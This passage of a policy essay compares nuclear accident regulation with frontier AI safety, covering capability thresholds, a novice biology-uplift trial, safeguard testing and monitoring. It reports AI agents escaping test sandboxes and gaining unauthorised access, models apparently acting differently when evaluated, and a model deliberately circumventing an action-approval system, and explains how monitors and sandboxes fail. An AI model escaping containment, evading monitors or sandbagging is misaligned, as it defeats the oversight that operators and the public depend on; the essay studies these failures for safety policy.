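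The critics have the better argument on this point. The site-by-site process produced improvements, and many operators checked their FLEX plans against the new hazard levels. But that process was a response to one set of letters, whereas section 50.155 will apply for as long as the plants run, and it doesn't require more protection when hazard estimates rise. European regulators have plants reassess natural hazards at least every ten years. The NRC's task force recommended something similar in 2011, but the NRC settled for having its staff track new hazard information.

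### Filtered vents and the cost test

An earlier decision had the same outcome. In 2012, the United States had 31 boiling water reactors with small Mark I or Mark II containments, similar to those at Fukushima Daiichi. Pressure rises quickly in these containments after a core melt, so operators are likely to need to vent them.

Another order of March 2012 required reliable vents at these plants. In November the NRC's staff recommended adding filters, which many European plants already had. The staff admitted that the benefits they could quantify did not cover the cost. They argued for the filters anyway because the estimates were very uncertain and the containment is an essential level of defence in depth.

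The Commission declined to order filters in March 2013. That June it ordered vents that would still work during a core melt, and it told the staff to study filtering for a possible rule. It ended that work in August 2015, after further analysis showed only a small benefit. The same month it refused to make guidelines for managing severe accidents compulsory and left them as a voluntary industry commitment.

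The result of this cost test depends on the assumed frequency of core melts, just as the sea wall's result in the earlier flood example depended on an assumed frequency. Suppose a filter costs $15 million and the reactor will run for 25 more years. At 2 × 10⁻⁵ core melts a year, the chance of one in that time is 1 in 2,000, and the filter has to prevent $30 billion of damage per accident to pay for itself. At 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year, it has to prevent only $3 billion. A PSA might give the lower frequency. The higher one is close to the worldwide historical rate if Three Mile Island and the three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi count as four melts in about 20,000 reactor-years. Critics can object that three of the four had the same cause, and that plants have improved since.

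FLEX and the filters responded to the same accident, but the Commission applied different tests to them. It treated the ability to survive a blackout as part of adequate protection, so nobody had to show that it was worth the money. It treated the filters as an additional improvement, which had to pass a cost-benefit calculation based on the kind of estimate that had misled TEPCO. The law does not say precisely where adequate protection ends, so the commissioners in effect chose which measures would face the cost test.

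### The rewriting of NRC rules since 2025

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to revise all of its regulations and to focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks". The NRC has since issued two broad proposals for reactors, in July and September 2026. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul, Bundling Decades of Modernization Into One* (POWER) describes the first, which is 553 pages long, and *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) lists the main contents of the second.

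The July proposal would add a definition of "beyond design basis event" to the general definitions for reactors. Draft guidance would then sort events into categories, mainly by how often their initiating events are expected to occur. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* says that events with their own regulation, such as station blackout, would keep their present treatment. Applicants could exclude some other events judged non-credible. The definitions would bind only applications made at least 180 days after the final rule takes effect, though existing operators could choose to adopt them.

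The NRC argues that this would direct resources to the accidents that matter. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying that the proposal "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". A frequency threshold would also make reviews more predictable, which critics of practical elimination have asked for too. But an applicant who drops an event at this stage is relying on an estimate of how often it occurs, and for rare natural hazards such estimates can be wrong by a factor of 100.

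FLEX is better protected than most requirements against an error of this kind, because section 50.155 assumes the loss of power without relying on an estimate of its frequency. FLEX could still weaken indirectly, because the rule ties the protection of portable equipment to the design-basis hazard levels, and the July draft guidance also covers how applicants choose those levels. According to Hale, the September proposal would apply a "more risk-informed, graded approach" to earthquake design. If that lowered a new plant's design earthquake, the shed for its generators could be weaker too. The September proposal would also change how the NRC sets new requirements for existing plants, which could affect any later attempt to restore what the majority removed in 2019.

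Another rule on events beyond the design basis is further along. Nuclear News' *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO* reports that in December 2025 the NRC proposed an expiry date for its requirement that designers assess the effects of a large aircraft crash. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 8 April 2026 as the publication date of the final rule.

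Section 50.155 was still in the code in full on 10 July 2026. Neither Nuclear News' summary of the July proposal's 17 main provisions nor Hale's list for September includes a change to it. In August, Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026) gave December as the expected date for the final version of the July proposal. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's timetable of 1 September gives 26 February 2027 for that version and 31 March 2027 for the final version of the September proposal. On the Alliance's timetable, American plants will end 2026 under the same FLEX requirements that the Commission approved in 2019.

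## Claiming that a catastrophic AI scenario is impossible or too unlikely

To exclude an accident, a nuclear designer lists the sequences that lead to it, tries to prove that each one is physically impossible, and if that fails, shows with high confidence that it is extremely unlikely. An AI developer could do the same for a scenario in which an untrained person succeeds with a biological weapon only because an AI model helped. This scenario is a reasonable candidate for exclusion because an outbreak is hard to contain once it begins.

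*Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on legal responsibility for AI disasters, calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) among the industries it examines, but says the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes can seem unclear by comparison. This difference affects every step of applying practical elimination to AI, starting with listing the scenarios to rule out.

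### Who writes the list

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the bloc's AI Act. Its chapter on the most advanced models, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, names four risks that every company signing it has to analyse:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
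- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

Each company also has to look for other risks and write scenarios for every risk it identifies. As in the nuclear method, analysts work down from types of harm, such as harm to public health or security, and up from 37 possible sources of risk, such as a model's ability to deceive people or its access to tools. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that a company must repeat the cycle of analysis and mitigation until every identified risk is acceptable. The cycle does not cover scenarios that nobody identified.

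Developers also keep their own lists. Sixteen of them signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024 (*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026), and companies have since published safety frameworks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The main categories were cyberattacks, biological weapons and the automation of AI research, but the companies treated them differently. Anthropic, for example, dropped the cyber category from its policy in February 2026, though it still tests for cyber capabilities.

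Under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, a catastrophic risk is one that could contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, through one of the causes listed in the law. California's list includes expert-level help with biological weapons, cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading human control. A scenario with an unlisted cause falls outside the definition, however many people it could harm. Anterola and colleagues add that California penalises developers only for failing to follow their own frameworks.

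A nuclear reviewer can check a list of bypass accidents against the plant's drawings, because only a finite number of pipes, cables and hatches pass through the containment wall. Nobody can draw such a boundary around a model that the public can use for almost anything and that other companies connect to their own software. The Code calls for open-ended testing, which may reveal behaviour nobody predicted, and for information about incidents and near misses. Both can uncover missing scenarios, but neither gives a reviewer an independent list to check against, which a PSA provides for a nuclear plant.

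A grid can still expose some gaps. Anterola and colleagues sort biological scenarios by attacker, target and means, with attackers ranging from novices to state programmes. All three developers' thresholds cover novices and two also cover expert teams, but none covers state programmes. A reviewer could add a column for how the developer releases the model and ask for an explanation of each empty cell. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) includes a developer checklist with examples such as adding at least one threat that nobody is discussing in the literature. This is useful, but one extra scenario can't show that the list is complete.

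### Arguing that the model can't help

The closest counterpart to physical impossibility is the inability argument, in which a developer shows that a model lacks a dangerous capability even with its safeguards removed. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) takes the term from a 2024 paper on safety cases by Clymer and colleagues, and distinguishes this argument from the claim that the finished model reliably refuses dangerous requests.

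A model that can't give decisive help in causing a catastrophe still can't if its filters fail or someone steals it, just as a crane that lifts loads only 5 metres can't drop one from 10. Anyone can measure the crane's limit, but nobody can yet read a model's abilities from its design, so the developer has to test the model and infer from its failures that it lacks the ability. The model may instead have failed because the testers prompted it badly, gave it too little computing time or left out a tool that a real user would have.

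Some versions of the claim are also weaker than they look. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example claim that a system is "not capable of causing serious harm, regardless of how it is modified or used", and part of its example evidence is that safety training makes the model refuse harmful requests. But a model that refuses these requests may still be capable of fulfilling them, and someone who can retrain it may be able to remove the refusals. Refusal training is closer to a valve that might fail to close than to a law of nature, and the IAEA would not accept a proof of impossibility that relies on a valve working.

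Researchers have begun to rely less on arguments that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reviews the objections to one safety case and finds that many would defeat an inability argument on its own. They weakened that case less because it relied heavily on safeguards. Feakins (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, returns to the methods of industries such as nuclear power and aerospace to rebuild AI safety cases, and applies the result to a case about weapons capabilities and a model that hides its aims.

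A developer might also argue that the obstacle to an attack lies outside the model, because written advice can't replace materials or hands-on skill. Anterola and colleagues describe an attack as a chain of stages that must all succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. If a stage that depends on knowledge already succeeds half the time, perfect advice on that stage can at most double the overall chance. If a physical stage succeeds once in 1,000 times, the overall chance can't exceed 1 in 1,000, however good the advice is on other stages.

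This argument is weaker where an attacker has several ways through a stage. If three independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, there is a 27% chance that at least one works. AI may also start to help with the physical stages, for example through laboratory automation. Anterola and colleagues therefore treat the protection as "a monitored, time-limited assumption rather than a standing fact". IRSN similarly regards practical elimination as valid only as long as the knowledge behind it is valid.

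### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the claim with what they describe as the largest public trial of its kind. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks. Together the tasks represented the steps of making a virus, though the virus used was harmless. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

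The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Taken alone, this result suggests that AI made no difference.

But so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. By a standard approximation, a trial would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate.

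Other results favoured the group with AI. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. The group with AI also finished one task, growing cells, about six days earlier. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They fitted this model after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the measure they had chosen beforehand.

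A factor of 1.42 matters more if people try often. Suppose ten people a year make a serious attempt and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. One would succeed about every 100 years. If the trial's estimate applied to the whole attempt, one would succeed about every 70 years, or every 38 years at the upper end of the estimate's interval.

Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, so the trial could not show whether AI would help someone set one up or obtain materials. Some people in the AI group hardly used the models, and 40% of the group never uploaded an image for analysis. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. A determined person with more practice might get more from the same models.

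The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn ordinary novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks, but it doesn't prove that the models can't do this. A nuclear regulator would accept a claim of impossibility only if the argument held for every user and every way of using the model, and 153 volunteers are a small sample of both.

### The thresholds that developers set

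Developers make the question testable by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that these thresholds are based on capability as a proxy for risk, rather than on the likelihood and severity of harm. The table paraphrases the biological thresholds in force in the spring of 2026, which Anterola and colleagues quote.

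| Developer | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons | CB-2: significantly helps expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19 |
| OpenAI | High: gives novices meaningful help with known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does the whole job without people |
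| Google DeepMind | Uplift level 1: helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale | None published |

The lower thresholds roughly describe the scenario in this section. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* finds phrases such as "meaningful uplift" too vague to enforce consistently. The companies also use different baselines. Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI, while OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021.

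A developer that used its own latest model as the baseline could miss a gradual rise in risk. If each new model made an attack 1.2 times as likely as the last, no single release would look alarming, but five releases would multiply the likelihood by about 2.5.

Developers have largely stopped claiming that their models cannot help novices cause serious harm. In May 2025, Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its lower threshold, and that summer OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having reached its High threshold, although it had no definitive evidence. Both companies acted as a precaution before Hong and colleagues published their results, which would not have justified concluding that the models were below these thresholds.

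According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, are two forms of the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from performing some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic treats the underlying model as past the lower threshold but not the higher one. The claim that Fable won't give a novice decisive help therefore depends on the safeguards, and the argument that the model lacks the ability now applies only to the expert scenario.

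The evidence for that remaining argument is thin. Anthropic relied heavily on the judgement of a small number of experts, and it disclosed no outside check of its conclusion on chemical and biological weapons. Earlier, it had run trials to measure how much its models improved the plans people wrote, and had treated a factor of 2 as a warning sign. Anterola and colleagues report factors of 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, from small samples and without confidence intervals. A result of 1.97 from a small sample can't show with high confidence that the true value is below 2.

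Anthropic has also changed the threshold itself. In April 2026 it acknowledged that many models already gave "significant help" to teams working on new weapons, if the wording of the higher threshold was taken literally. It said that this reading didn't match the risk the policy was meant to address, and that it would probably revise the text. Under the next version, the test was whether a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a website that tracks changes to companies' terms.

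Anthropic calls the change a clarification, and the old wording may well have been a poor measure of danger. But Anthropic sets the threshold, tests the model and judges the result itself. In nuclear regulation, an applicant can argue that an accident is practically eliminated, but the regulator has to agree.

### Ten thousand failed attempts

Once a developer relies on safeguards, it has to argue that they are extremely unlikely to fail. If testers make 10,000 attempts to get forbidden help from the finished model and all of them fail, the success rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, by the rule used earlier for reactor vessels. With a million real attempts a year, up to 300 could succeed. The true number might be zero, but the tests can't show that. To lower the bound to one success a year, testers would need three million failed attempts in a row.

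Getting an answer out of a model is only one step towards an attack. If one in 10,000 of the people who got an answer went on to cause a catastrophe, the upper bound would be 0.03 catastrophes a year, or one every 33 years. Finland's limit for large releases from a reactor is one every two million years. With the same assumptions, testers would need 600 million failed attempts to bring the upper bound down to that limit. The one-in-10,000 figure is invented, because nobody has data from which to estimate it.

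The calculation also treats the test attempts as independent. Suppose the 10,000 attempts were 200 variations on each of 50 methods of getting around the safeguards, and that each method works in all its variations or in none. The testers have then tested only 50 independent cases, and up to about 6% of all such methods might work. Safeguards can also share weaknesses. One way of disguising a question might fool both the model's refusal training and the filter that checks its answers, just as one flood can disable every generator in a basement.

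### Attackers who adapt and models that change

Unlike the faults that make a relief valve fail, attackers adapt. An attacker whose request the model refuses can reword it, split it into harmless-looking parts or try another model, then share any method that works. If 5,000 people copied the method before the developer blocked it, the number of successes would depend on how quickly the developer noticed, and the safeguards' failure rate in tests would be of little use in predicting it. Developers can adapt too, by watching for suspicious requests and closing accounts, but only where people use the model through a service the developer controls. Anyone who has downloaded a model can change it and remove its safeguards.

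The Code takes some of this into account. Testers must be at least as skilled at drawing out a model's abilities as the attackers in the scenario, and must test the safeguards under attack. Companies must also leave a safety margin in case the model's abilities improve after the tests, the tests missed some abilities, or people circumvent the safeguards. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. It suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, whereas attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is available.

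Tests of AI models can miss abilities for reasons that don't apply to testing a pump. On a simulated cyberattack that Anterola and colleagues discuss, models did up to 59% better with ten times as much computing, and their performance showed no sign of levelling off. A tester who stopped at the smaller amount of computing would have underestimated them. Some recent models also seem to detect when people are evaluating them, and a model that did worse for that reason would look less dangerous than it is.

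The models also change faster than researchers can publish trials of them. By the time Hong and colleagues published their trial in February 2026, six months after it ended, Anthropic alone had released two further generations of its largest model. The results may therefore be a poor guide to newer systems. On a test of practical virology knowledge where experts score about 22%, Claude Opus 4 scored about 35% in May 2025 and GPT-5.5 about 52% in April 2026.

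Developers deal with the pace of releases partly by comparing each model with an earlier one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated 28 May, concludes that the model doesn't advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, makes a similar comparison with Claude Fable 5. Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September, before an eight-week trial that began with the release of Opus 5 could have finished.

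The Code allows this kind of comparison if the new model scores no higher on relevant tests and the company foresees no materially different scenario. The comparison is a sensible way to save effort, but any mistake about the earlier model carries over to the new one. If the earlier model turns out not to have been safe, the company has six months to find another model to compare with or to treat the new one as needing a full assessment.

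### Whether to set a number

Other industries set numerical limits on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Britain's nuclear regulator regards a risk of death above 10⁻⁴ a year as unacceptable and one below 10⁻⁶ as broadly acceptable.

Supporters of numerical risk limits for AI argue that without them, each company decides for itself what is safe enough. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) contrasts AI with nuclear energy, which has established risk thresholds. It argues that because AI has no agreed risk tolerance, its promoters have been able to substitute the logic of an arms race. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 0% on whether it stated its risk tolerance in numbers.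 The company had described severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but had given no probability for any specific risk.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes basing risk limits on both likelihood and impact, and making them stricter when the analysis covers fewer kinds of harm. For example, if society would accept a total risk of 10⁻⁴ a year and the scenarios a developer has studied make up a fifth of it, the limit for those scenarios should be 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year. This allows for scenarios missing from the analysis, although nobody knows what share of the risk the studied scenarios cover.

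Sceptics reply that the estimates are too unreliable to be used this way, and for biological weapons the strongest evidence comes from people who tried to make such an estimate. Anterola and colleagues set out to calculate expected harm by multiplying the number of attempts a year, the chance that each succeeds, and the harm from a success. For cybercrime they could use records of past attacks. For biological weapons they found that they could observe none of the three terms, because sophisticated modern attacks have effectively never happened. Experts can supply estimates, but nobody can check them against events. Anterola and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too thin to set a numerical threshold.

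Nuclear engineers estimate the probability of accidents that have never happened, so a lack of past catastrophes is not by itself a reason not to try. But engineers can build their estimates from the failure records of tested parts, such as valves. The stages of a biological attack have no comparable records, and an attacker would be deliberately trying to complete them.

Even where data exist, the figures are uncertain. In the cyber calculation, giving the public access to an advanced model added an estimated $68 billion of harm a year. But Anterola and colleagues started from a global cybercrime figure that could lie anywhere between $100 billion and $1 trillion, and used their own assumptions about how much each form of restricted access would reduce the harm. They therefore based their proposed threshold on a capability test rather than the dollar figure. The threshold applies once a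 model completes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network within a fixed computing budget. GPT-5.5 had done so in 2 of 10 runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, while earlier models never had.

That leads to a middle position, in which risk estimates inform a decision but don't determine it. Anterola and colleagues, following a 2024 paper by Koessler and colleagues, use risk estimates to set capability thresholds and leave the decision to release a model to wider judgement. The Code asks companies to estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but it also accepts words such as "moderate" or "critical" instead of figures. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* favours limits but warns that relying on probabilities alone could narrow attention to dangers that can be quantified.

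For the biological scenario, the middle position is the most defensible, and it is close to how WENRA and the IAEA use frequencies. An estimate can show which assumption matters most, as in the relief-line example, and a developer who has to publish an estimate also has to publish its assumptions. But a developer who met a numerical limit with the invented "one in 10,000" above would not have shown that the scenario is that unlikely.

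Anterola and colleagues describe what a usable biological threshold would need. Experts would estimate a range for how much AI improves the chance of success at each stage of an attack, and a simulation would combine the ranges. The threshold would apply if the 90th percentile of the results exceeded a limit set in advance, such as a doubling. Only gains at the stages that now hold attackers back would count, since models already do well at the others. Nobody has yet published these stage-by-stage estimates, though a group led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on the problem for the EU.

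## Safeguards for AI that do not depend on probability estimates

A deterministic backstop doesn't require probability estimates, which nobody has for AI catastrophes. As in the European stress tests, an AI developer could assume that a safeguard has failed and measure how long people would have to act. As in FLEX, it could also keep some means of response that the same failure can't disable. By the end of 2026, developers had begun doing some of this, mostly because their safeguards had failed.

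### Isolation that did not hold

Developers test models for dangerous abilities in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from the internet and other systems. Many of these models act as agents, using software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. In 2026, agents being tested or trained repeatedly reached systems outside their sandboxes.

| When | What happened | Who reported it |
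|---|---|---|
| July | Agents in an internal cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | OpenAI |
| Disclosed in July | In three incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations during tests | Anthropic |
| Early August | Recent models from both companies took unauthorised actions on the internet in a routine test | UK AI Security Institute |
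| 20 September | A model in training reached the internet and contacted an outside chatbot | OpenAI |

*急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) covers the first three, and Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* describes the fourth. Meta has reported similar incidents, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control".

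Some models got past working barriers. In other cases, a configuration error had left a route to the internet open, and the testers had told the model that it was in a simulation. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* concludes that the boundaries described in the instructions differed from those the technology enforced. The first step of a European stress test is meant to catch this kind of mismatch by checking that the plant complies with its own design basis.

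OpenAI's September incident came a month after the company announced that it was hardening its research environments. By then it had reduced the connections through which a model might reach the internet, keeping a few for purposes such as logging. When it had its own agents attack the remaining services, they found weaknesses in almost all of them.

Outsiders don't know how many tests the companies ran, so they can't calculate a failure rate from the incidents. But a backstop doesn't require a failure rate, and the July incident alone would justify planning the next test on the assumption that the sandbox will fail.

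### What an AI stress test would measure

Adapted to a model in training, the European method might have five steps:

1. State what the sandbox is supposed to block, and check that it does.
2. Set stronger and stronger models against it until one gets out.
3. Whatever the result, assume that a model is out. Measure how long it takes to notice, to decide and to stop it.
4. Assume that the monitoring has failed too, and list who else might notice.
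5. Assume that someone has copied the model, and list what would still limit the harm.

OpenAI has done parts of the second and third steps. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes how the company has its strongest models continually try to reach the internet, cross security boundaries and contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI has also replayed the recorded activity from July through the monitoring system it has since expanded. According to BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert in the replay about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face.

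OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Stopping the model then takes up to 35 seconds. The whole response should take about an hour, compared with the 30 hours or more available in July.

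The cliff edge is therefore the agents' speed. If later agents did the same things 30 times as fast, they would reach their target about when the response was complete. Faster models, or more agents working in parallel, could use up that margin even if the safeguards stayed the same. A nuclear operator can calculate how quickly water will boil off, but an AI developer has no comparable limit on how quickly the next model will work.

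The replay is also an easy test of the monitoring. OpenAI's engineers expanded it after the incident, so they knew what it had to catch, and recorded agents can't react to being watched. The real incident in September is better evidence. The monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still under way.

A full stress test would also include more alerts than the staff can check in time. Suppose a software fault sets off 50 serious alerts at once, and each of the two people on duty needs 15 minutes to check one. They can clear four within half an hour. Under OpenAI's rule they would have to pause the other 46 jobs, which errs on the safe side. But if this happened often, researchers would press for a less sensitive alarm, so a reviewer should ask how many alerts are false and how the company has adjusted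 the alarm over time.

### Stopping a model

The 35-second figure comes from a system that OpenAI announced on 9 November and describes in *Control Room*. Every research job gets an identifier. Before the servers running a model produce any output for a job, they check with Control Room whether the job still has permission. If a researcher or the monitoring system has stopped the job, the servers produce no output for it. The delay arises because the servers store permissions briefly instead of checking them at every request.

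If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests until it works again, so this design doesn't rely on the job to shut itself down. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) reports that this rule already covers all of OpenAI's research on frontier models, and that the company says it can take its public services offline with existing tools.

AI has an advantage over nuclear power here, because a model produces nothing once its computing power is cut off, while a reactor still produces decay heat after shutdown. Refusing by default is therefore nearly always the safe choice for AI. In a reactor, a valve that closes when the power fails may cut off the cooling water.

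Actions a model took before it was stopped can still cause harm afterward. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the research job may keep running after it loses permission, though it gets no more output from the model. A program that an agent started earlier might therefore continue, and Control Room has no authority over programs on someone else's computers. A complete plan for stopping a model would include finding and removing such programs.

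Shutting down AI models may also become more disruptive. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. If a company relies on models for its defense, an emergency stop of all its models would halt that defense too. A nuclear plant has the same difficulty with any system used in both normal operation and emergencies.

OpenAI has published no independent test results for Control Room and no figures on how often it has used it. The 35 seconds start only once a person or the monitoring system has decided to intervene. If the monitoring failed, the company would not know when to press the stop button, even if the button worked, just as the operators of Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi could not see the state of their reactor.

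### Removing the route out and guarding the weights

In October OpenAI went further and resumed training its most advanced models without live internet access, using stored copies of web pages instead. Anthropic had begun restricting access for its newest models two weeks earlier, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). The nuclear equivalent is building a plant on a dry site, so that its protection from flooding doesn't depend on a sea wall.

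The objection to separating data centres from the internet is its cost. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that it would in effect mean moving research teams into the data centres, and he doubted that this was worthwhile for a company acting alone. An OpenAI security engineer made the related point that thousands of researchers build and change the training environments, which need many different tools and resources. OpenAI's less drastic solution uses sandboxes, virtual machines and network barriers around the whole cluster of computers. This is much better than an open connection, but it still depends on software being configured correctly.

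Isolation also has to prevent theft. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer being able to monitor it or shut it down. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers that number typical of what AI tools are finding across the industry. If so, other developers also have thousands of weaknesses and may not have looked for them.

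OpenAI says it stores its model weights separately from the company's shared code. But Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, relaying a Reuters investigation, reports that staff had warned executives and the board about overly broad access to internal documents. Researchers also often changed internal testing tools without a rigorous security check of each change.

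Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't recall them, and neither a pause nor Control Room would affect a copy on someone else's computer. Many published models may be too weak on the day of release to matter for catastrophic scenarios, but users can go on improving a model for years. A developer who plans to publish weights should therefore run the fifth step of the stress test first, and assume that someone will remove every safeguard inside the model.

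### Help that comes from outside

FLEX includes regional centres that a flood at the plant would not reach. The closest equivalent for biological weapons is control over materials. A synthetic DNA supplier that checks its customers and their orders can refuse a suspicious order, whichever AI model helped the customer and however that model's filters failed. This protection is only as strong as the least careful supplier, and it does not protect against cyberattacks.

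The victims of a cyberattack are its first outside responders, and they need a warning. A developer with working monitoring could give one. In the July replay, OpenAI would have had more than 30 hours to tell Hugging Face to expect an attack. California's SB 53 generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A report after 15 days is useful for learning from an incident but comes too late to help with the response.

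The United States and China have taken steps towards an incident hotline, which Amodei (2026) welcomes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A hotline can pass on a warning, but somebody still has to act on it. A FLEX plan names the crew, the equipment and the connection point. An AI version would have to name the people at each developer, computing provider and affected company who can cut off access, and those people would have to rehearse the calls at night as well as in office hours.

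### Whether the safeguards fail together

OpenAI describes its protections as layers that back each other up, and says the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

In the monitoring system, for example, the first stage reads the model's internal activity and passes suspicious cases to other AI models, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. The second stage can't catch what the first misses, so the two stages are not redundant. If the first flags 90% of dangerous actions and the second recognises 95% of those it receives, together they catch 85.5%, fewer than the first stage alone. The second stage is still valuable because it reduces false alarms.

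Monitors that read a model's written reasoning depend on the model writing down what it intends. In September OpenAI recommended hiding this reasoning from the software that scores the model during training. Otherwise, training could teach the model to write reasoning that looks good, and every monitor that relies on the reasoning would become less reliable at once. Readings of the model's internal activity add some diversity because they don't depend on what it writes.

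AI models also increasingly build and test the safeguards. OpenAI uses its strongest models to attack its own sandboxes, and Anthropic is using Claude to write software that replaces outside suppliers' products. Both are sensible ways to find or avoid weaknesses that people have missed. But a similar model testing the software may miss the same flaw as the model that wrote it, just as two valves from one factory can share a defect.

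A developer can measure some of this dependence more easily than a nuclear operator can. Suppose testers simulate 1,000 escape attempts and test both the sandbox and the monitoring on all of them. The sandbox fails in 50, and the monitoring misses 50.

| | If the failures are independent | If they share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Escapes from the sandbox | 50 | 50 |
| Escapes that the monitoring also misses | 2 or 3 | 20 |
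| Share of escapes that the monitoring catches | 95% | 60% |

These figures are invented. In both columns, a company could truthfully report two safeguards that each work 95% of the time. A regulator needs the number in the last row, which shows how well the monitoring works when the sandbox has already failed. A company can use computing time to generate enough escapes to calculate it, but a nuclear operator cannot flood a plant 1,000 times to get the equivalent number.

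The test result would cover only the attacks that the testers thought of. This matters more for AI than for floods because an agent with a goal may try one route after another, and a fixed backstop can become weaker as models learn about it and how to work around it. In July OpenAI paused internal use of a new model after the model deliberately got around a system that approved its actions, using steps that could each look acceptable alone.

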